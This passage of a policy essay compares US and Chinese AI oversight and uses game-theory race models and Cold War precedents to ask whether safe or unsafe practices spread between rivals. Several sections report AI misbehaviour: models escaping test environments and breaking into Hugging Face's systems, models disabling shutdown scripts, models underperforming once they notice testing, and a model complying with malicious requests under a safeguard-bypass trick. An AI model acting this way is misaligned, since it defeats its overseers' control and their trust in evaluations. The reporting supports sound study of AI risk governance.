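| Must the company take part? | Yes | No |
| Who can refuse release? | The internet regulator | Only the company |
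| Time | As long as the review takes, often months | Up to 30 days |

Little suggests that Washington took the idea from China, apart from the Chinese procedure being almost three years older. The two procedures share almost no details, and the United States had its own precedents in Biden's 2023 order and CAISI's agreements with developers. According to Mondaq (2026), a legal analysis website, the catalyst was the arrival of more capable frontier models. The Chinese filing also has domestic roots, because regulators had required security assessments of new technology for online news since 2017.

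Competition with China seems to have weakened the American order. Trump was due to sign a version on 21 May but postponed the ceremony because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) describes the earlier draft as nearly identical, but the final order made an important change by cutting the review to 30 days. The draft had proposed 90, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

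### What a comparison of documents can show

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese and American documents to find out how far the two countries agree on AI risk. It covers 44 documents collected in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, standards, company white papers and the technical reports that accompany new models. Researchers fluent in both languages read them line by line and marked 430 passages by the risk or method of governance each discussed. Two authors then independently graded the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and resolved their disagreements through discussion.

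The overlap was graded strong on two risks, that users can't see how a system works and that it performs unreliably. It was also graded strong on two ways of governing AI, using AI to make AI safer and bringing companies, experts and officials together for consultation. It was moderate on most other risks, including dangerous capabilities and bias, and on model evaluation and outside auditing. It was weak on privacy, legal liability and disclosure.

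The strong grades went to topics that hardly anyone would oppose. The moderate grades show that the same words can refer to different practices. Both countries' documents mention chemical weapons. Officials in Washington asked how much a model adds to what an attacker could already find on the internet, while CAICT filed hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. TC260 included chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 version of its standard but removed them from a later draft.

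The two sets of documents also come from different kinds of author, as the study's own counts show.

| Who wrote the marked passages | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 115 (48%) | 22 (12%) |
| Government and ruling party | 82 (34%) | 161 (85%) |
| Legislature and others | 44 (18%) | 6 (3%) |
| Total | 241 | 189 |

The study therefore largely compares Chinese companies with the American government. Chinese companies that sell abroad and read American research may sound more American than their regulators do. One Tencent white paper, for instance, refers to American model evaluations. Many of the American passages come from Biden's order, which Trump revoked after the researchers finished their analysis. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that documents may not show how policies work in practice. They did not formally measure how often the coders agreed, so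 readers can't tell how much the grades depend on who assigned them.

The study also measures similarity at only one moment. Someone would have to repeat the comparison with documents from 2026 to find out whether the two countries have moved closer. But the study was meant to find subjects that diplomats could usefully discuss, and a single snapshot is enough for that.

### Testing the rival's models

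CAISI tests Chinese models, as the American strategy of July 2025 requires. It published its first large comparison that September, covering three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also reported that the DeepSeek models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

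Lutnick, whose department also runs the AI export programme, was plainly using a safety test to promote American products. His motive doesn't make the findings wrong, and Chinese testers have found similar weaknesses. CAICT reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output tripled when testers tried to provoke it. The findings on government narratives are more open to suspicion, because American officials had to decide which statements about China are misleading. In effect, CAISI now runs a political test on Chinese models, as the Chinese regulator does, although American users can ignore the result.

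The British institute tests models from both countries, and Britain doesn't compete with either in the way they compete with each other, so its work gives some idea of what testing looks like with less at stake. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped from a closed environment where the institute was testing it, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A month earlier OpenAI's agents had escaped and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Hugging Face analysed the break-in with a Chinese open-weight model because the more tightly restricted American ones had proved less useful.

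Chinese officials have made similar accusations about Western models. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. Fu Ying had argued in 2025 that open models, an area where China is strong, are safer than Western companies' closed models because outsiders can find their faults, though she granted that open models may be easier to misuse.

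### China's warnings about loss of control

Chen's article came in the middle of a series of Chinese statements about AI escaping human control. Official concern predates 2026. In September 2024 TC260, which works under the internet regulator, published a safety framework that did not rule out future AI obtaining resources on its own, copying itself and competing with humans for control. A second version a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence.

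In 2026 the warnings came from higher levels of government. In May the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The Straits Times reports that developers must be able to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and that users should keep the final say over its decisions. In July Xi Jinping spoke at the Shanghai conference. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati observes that this was his first known mention of "loss of control" in connection with AI specifically. In January he had raised the subject in connection with future technologies in general.

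TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September, the day after Chen's article appeared. The committee writes that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people should be alert to whether its development will outrun their ability to foresee and control it. One box describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and others that deliberately did worse once they noticed they were being tested.

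The box is good evidence that the two countries profess shared concerns. The committee attributes the incidents to industry reports, and they match experiments that Western researchers had published. Palisade Research, an American group, reported in 2025 that an OpenAI model had rewritten the script meant to shut it down. A Chinese government committee has thus based part of its case on research from the rival country. Zheng Nanning, an AI expert who briefed the party's Politburo in April 2025, may be one of the people who influenced the framework. At the Shanghai conference that July, 14 months before the framework, he warned that self-improving AI could slip out of control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. There is no record that the drafters took the warning from him.

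Arcesati doubts that Chinese leaders mean quite the same thing by "control" as Western safety researchers do. In Chinese policy the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and the party's theory journal had just used the idea to cover the preservation of human judgement in general. TC260's framework supports her caution. It lists countries' use of export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software as a safety risk, and it calls promoting AI innovation the first priority.

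Beijing has been less welcoming when Americans give the warning. In the autumn of 2026, researchers at Anthropic said that AI might escape control and even cause human extinction, and the company's chief executive called for slower development. The state newspaper Global Times called this a Cold War tactic. According to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), Beijing dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and saw the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. Beijing can consistently believe that the danger is real and that an American company has selfish reasons for stressing it. But it is convenient for a government that is catching up to accept that the danger is real while rejecting a slowdown.

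Xiaomeng Lu, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group who also contributed to the DigiChina collection, offers another reason for the change of tone. While Chinese models lagged, officials treated the safety of the most advanced models as a distant concern. Now that Chinese companies are close to the frontier, the government has to address the subjects other countries care about if it wants to lead international discussions. On this account, the two countries' positions are becoming more alike because their industries are, without either needing to copy the other.

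It is too early to say how much of this will reach companies. The framework is guidance without legal force. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, expects Xi's speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter limits on what Chinese developers may publish. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, said in August that China was speeding up its work on broader AI legislation. The clearest sign that the changes are reaching companies would be a revised filing standard. The current one requires a company to prove that its chatbot refuses 285 out of 300 forbidden questions, but not yet that the model will shut down when told to.

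## Whether safe or unsafe practices spread more easily

Both safe and dangerous practices can spread between rival states. The Shanghai AI Laboratory tests models with software that the British safety institute gave away, and the American military flies an attack drone modelled on one that Iran never meant to share. If dangerous practices spread more easily, competition will tend to make rivals converge on them.

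### Three features that help a practice spread

A state can't copy a practice it doesn't know about. Engineers can work out most of a captured drone's design, and anyone can read a published export rule. But outsiders can't tell whether an officer approved each strike, so they have no example to follow. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that racing is likely to promote secrecy.

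How easily a practice spreads also depends on whether it helps a side that adopts it alone. An army gains from cheap attack drones whether or not its enemy has them, but few armies will limit their own drones unless the enemy does too.

The third feature is whether the practice slows its user down. A month of testing can delay a product by a month. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* states that it is faster and easier to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) without regard for safety than to build it safely.

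| Practice | Can a rival see it? | Does it pay if only one side has it? | Does it slow its user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap attack drone | Yes, after capturing one | Yes | No |
| Testing a model before release | Only if someone publishes the results | Partly, by protecting the state's own users | Yes |
| A person approving every strike | No | Partly, by preventing mistakes | Yes |
| A lock on a nuclear weapon | No | Yes | Slightly |

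The drone has all three advantages and the approval rule has almost none, which suggests that dangerous practices spread more easily. But the nuclear lock is a safeguard that benefits a state even if its enemy never fits one. A state can also make a practice more visible by telling its rival about it.

### A race in which caution costs time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the simplest model of how haste affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of success, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of a working AI and a 30 percent chance of a disaster.

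A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its enmity, which measures how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues let capability range from 0 to µ, so µ sets how much capability matters in the race. If µ is large, skill mostly decides who wins and a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

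Suppose two teams know each other's capability. Let s be the leader's safety level, w the weight, e the enmity, and d the lead as a share of the range of capability. The lead is then worth w × d points.

1. The team behind can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − w × d.
2. If it overtakes, its payoff is its own chance of success, just under s − w × d.
3. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, so the team behind can expect (1 − e) × s.
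4. Overtaking therefore pays when s − w × d is greater than (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s being greater than w × d ÷ e.

The leader can choose a safety level of up to w × d ÷ e without tempting the other team to overtake. If that figure is 1 or more, the leader takes every precaution. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, calculated that the team behind chooses 1 − e times the leader's level. The table uses a weight (w) of 1 and a lead (d) of 0.2.

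| | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's safety level | 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.2 ÷ 1 = 0.2 |
| Chance of disaster | 60% | 80% |
| Safety level of the team behind | 0.2 | 0 |

If the leader chose a caution level of 0.6 at an enmity of 0.5, the other team could win with a level just under 0.4. It would prefer that to the 0.3 it could expect by staying behind, so the leader can't be that cautious without being overtaken. A larger lead or a greater weight on capability would let the leader be more cautious. With a weight of 2, the leader's level would double to 0.8.

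The chance of disaster is about 42 percent at an enmity of 0.5 and 67 percent at an enmity of 1 when averaged over every pair of capabilities the two teams might have, rather than only a lead of 0.2.

In both columns the two teams' safety levels differ by 0.2, the same as the lead. Higher enmity lowers both teams' safety levels by the same amount, so their practices don't become more alike. If the lead shrinks, their practices converge on taking no precautions.

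### What condemnation might do to the race

Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as given and don't discuss what rivals say about each other. If condemnation raises enmity, their formula implies that it also makes both sides less careful. This is an inference, and no study cited here has measured it.

The inference is plausible because enmity partly reflects what a government thinks would happen if its rival won. A government that repeatedly calls its rival's AI a threat to civilisation may convince its own officials that losing would be nearly as bad as a disaster. In the example above, a rise in enmity from 0.5 to 0.6 would cut the leader's safety level from 0.4 to 0.33. A rise from 0.9 to 1 would cut it only from 0.22 to 0.2. If the inference is right, condemnation reduces safety most between rivals that are still on tolerable terms.

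The effect is probably smaller in practice. Hostility causes condemnation as well as resulting from it, so harsh words may only reflect an enmity that already exists. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity can also be high because the technology would give its owner a great advantage, and speeches can't change that much. Condemnation of a reckless practice may also bring penalties that the model leaves out, such as lost customers or allies.

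The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, but some safety work makes a product better. For example, training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers makes it less harmful and more useful. A company would do that with or without a race because it improves the product, and its rivals would copy it for the same reason.

### When openness backfires

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. With two teams, a weight of 1 and an enmity of 0.5, both would take every precaution if neither knew any team's capability, but knowing each other's capabilities would bring the 42 percent risk. But the result assumes that the team with the highest score always wins.

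Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck by adding a number for the race's decisiveness, meaning how reliably a small advantage brings victory. If one state's score is 0.1 higher than its rival's, it wins 52 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 73 percent at 10 and more than 99 percent at 50. A state has little reason to cut corners for a 52 percent chance of winning, so races generally become more dangerous as decisiveness rises.

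When rivals are open about their capabilities, those that discover they are far apart compete less, because the weaker one has little hope of winning, but those that discover they are close cut corners to get ahead. In the main numerical example in Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity at 0.9, openness is safer than secrecy up to a decisiveness of about 6 and more dangerous above that. They expect decisiveness to be low early in research, when nobody knows what will work, and high near the end.

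Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the danger of secrecy. Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles to their 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that accurate Soviet disclosure might have prevented a dangerous build-up. But the United States had more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965, so most of its expansion came after it learned the truth. Fear of falling behind may explain the start of the build-up better than its size.

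They also considered races in which the loser can cause a disaster too, as a second AI laboratory could. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it is less cautious. This assumption fits AI better than the original one, that only the winner's precautions matter.

### When sharing safety knowledge backfires

Sharing safety methods with a rival is different from revealing how advanced one's own programme is. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), studies when better safety leads to more disasters. In its model, two states gradually learn about a risky technology. At each stage, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The last option gives it the best chance of winning but also the highest risk of a disaster that harms both states.

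In one example, the enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster at each attempt, both states always deploy it. Between 17 and 20 percent, the trailing state holds back until it catches up. Above 20 percent, the leader holds back as well, and once the states are level, both use only the weaker version.

Suppose a scientist finds a way to cut the risk of the most powerful version from 21 to 16 percent and shares it with both sides. Each attempt is safer, but both states start making attempts they would otherwise have avoided, and the total risk goes up. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. A finding that cut the risk to 2 percent would be worth sharing because the added safety would outweigh the extra use. They give autonomous weapons as a possible case of risk compensation. Armies have held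 back fully autonomous robots partly because they fear mistakes, so a modest safety improvement might persuade them to deploy the robots too early.

Small safety improvements are more likely to backfire when enmity is low, because friendlier rivals are already more cautious. Bitter rivals may already be using the most dangerous version, in which case any improvement helps. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share their results until they can reduce the risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead. They also found that lower enmity never raised the risk of disaster, so these results don't justify keeping rivals hostile.

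The model also complicates the advice to avoid close races. Armstrong and colleagues found that a narrow lead makes the leader careless. Stafford and colleagues found that if enmity is high, the most dangerous rival may be one that is behind but can still win by gambling on a less safe system. If it caught up, it could compete just as well with a safer one. The results differ because the newer model lets states wait and learn, and the earlier one doesn't.

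Newer models give reasons to doubt that safety research alone would end a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes conditions in which players race however large the shared catastrophe is. One possible explanation is that if a rival is going to take the risk anyway, holding back does not protect a state from the disaster, while racing at least gives it a chance of winning.

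*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety researchers try to keep up. It followed the call by Anthropic's chief executive for slower development. Faster safety progress makes a joint slowdown easier to sustain, but the firms may still race even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI can. At moderate levels of danger, racing and slowing down are both stable, so each firm's expectations of the other can decide which happens.

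A leader can also share other knowledge in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the lagging state gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. When the rewards of leadership are high, the pact works only if the gap between the rivals is of certain sizes. The closest precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and got access to civilian nuclear technology.

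### The locks on nuclear weapons

Permissive action links are locks that keep a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. In December 1960 members of Congress visited bases in Europe where allied aircraft stood ready with American nuclear bombs and little more than an American sentry prevented an unauthorised take-off. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered the locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

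Washington wanted Moscow to have such locks too, because a Soviet weapon fired without orders could start a war just as easily as an American one. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, discussed the American locks in a speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) states that the United States shared "basic designs" with the Soviet Union. The source it cites, a 2024 article by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, describes the sharing of only the general concepts behind the locks. Either way, the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

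This is one of the clearest cases of a state trying to give its rival a safeguard, but it is weaker evidence that the rival copied it. The Soviet Union later fitted its own locks, though its leaders had good reason to worry about disobedient officers without American prompting. The American information probably made the idea easier to accept, and perhaps quicker to develop.

The locks also met resistance from people who thought they would slow a launch. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later wrote that the US Air Force kept the unlocking code on its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force has denied that it used such a code. If Blair was right, the Air Force installed the locks but did not use them as intended, a case of organisational decoupling.

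Suspicion can stop a safeguard from spreading even between states that cooperate. The *New York Times* reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million since 2001 helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons. The United States did not supply locks for the weapons, partly because American law limited sharing them. Pakistani officials also feared that American equipment might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. A country can adopt a general idea without this risk because it can build its own version.

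### Which AI safety work rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues ask the same question about AI. They judge how far cooperating with a rival on each of four kinds of safety work risks advancing AI in general, helping the rival catch up, revealing secrets, and giving the rival a chance to do harm.

| Area of work | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival catch up | Reveals secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
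|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means methods for checking claims about AI systems, such as a company's claim that it used only a stated amount of computing power to train a system. Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure includes shared computers and testing software. Evaluations measure what a model can do.

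Evaluations are riskier to share because a good test has to draw out a model's full ability. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which began as a prompting technique and now appears in some models' standing instructions. Tests of whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon may also reveal what the testers know about those weapons. Sharing tests for false or biased answers is much less risky.

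The researchers conclude that verification and protocols suit cooperation best, without ruling out the others. Some infrastructure is also easy to share, including the British testing software Inspect. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements and cover only the risks of cooperation. Protocols rate best largely because they contain what everyone already knows, so a rival learns little from them. Verification may matter more because it could let each side check promises it now has to take on trust.

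Verification has precedents. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare methods for checking a limit on the size of tests. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members fly over each other's territory, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution, so each country knew in advance what the others could see. Something similar might work for data centres, but inspectors could learn about hardware and security while counting chips, and a state that helped design the checking equipment might leave itself a secret way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people who find flaws in them.

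Scientists already cooperate more than their governments do. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the foreign country whose researchers most often co-wrote AI safety papers with Americans, and it stayed ahead through 2022. Most American AI safety papers still had no foreign co-author.

### Copying a programme that had ended

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks. Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and other countries agreed not to develop, produce or stockpile them. The convention did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly enlarged its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation set up in the early 1970s that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business.

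Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who emigrated to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme. They assumed that the Americans had only hidden their work better. Washington had given up the programme, but it may also have encouraged this suspicion. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, wrote in 2000 that American intelligence had used double agents to convince Moscow that a secret programme continued.

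The Soviet programme had other causes. It dated from the 1920s, and in the early 1970s leading Soviet biologists told the government that their field had fallen behind the West and that genetics could produce new weapons. They gained money and laboratories from that argument. The programme would probably have continued even if nobody had doubted Nixon, though the doubts made it easier to defend. Soviet scientists, at least, believed that they were matching an American programme, which had by then ended.

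Haste and secrecy made the work more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the programme operated in closed cities left off most maps, and that Soviet biologists put performance ahead of safety partly because they feared the Americans would catch up. Pathogens escaped from Soviet laboratories several times, according to Stafford and colleagues. In the worst known case, in April 1979, anthrax spores from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Alibek blamed workers who had removed a clogged filter and not replaced it. Soviet officials attributed the deaths to contaminated meat, and Russia acknowledged the military's role only in 1992, under President Boris Yeltsin.

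American officials announced both the locks and the renunciation, and outsiders could not easily verify either, but copying them carried different risks. A Soviet general could fit a lock whether or not the Americans had told the truth about theirs. To copy Nixon's renunciation, the Soviet Union had to give up a weapon that it thought the Americans still had. Like the renunciation, an agreement to stop training the most powerful AI models would require a state to trust its rival, and so does a promise to keep people in control of weapons.

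In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to allow visits to each other's biological sites to settle such doubts. Russian teams visited American plants owned by the drug company Pfizer, and disputes over access and trade secrets followed. The visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories.
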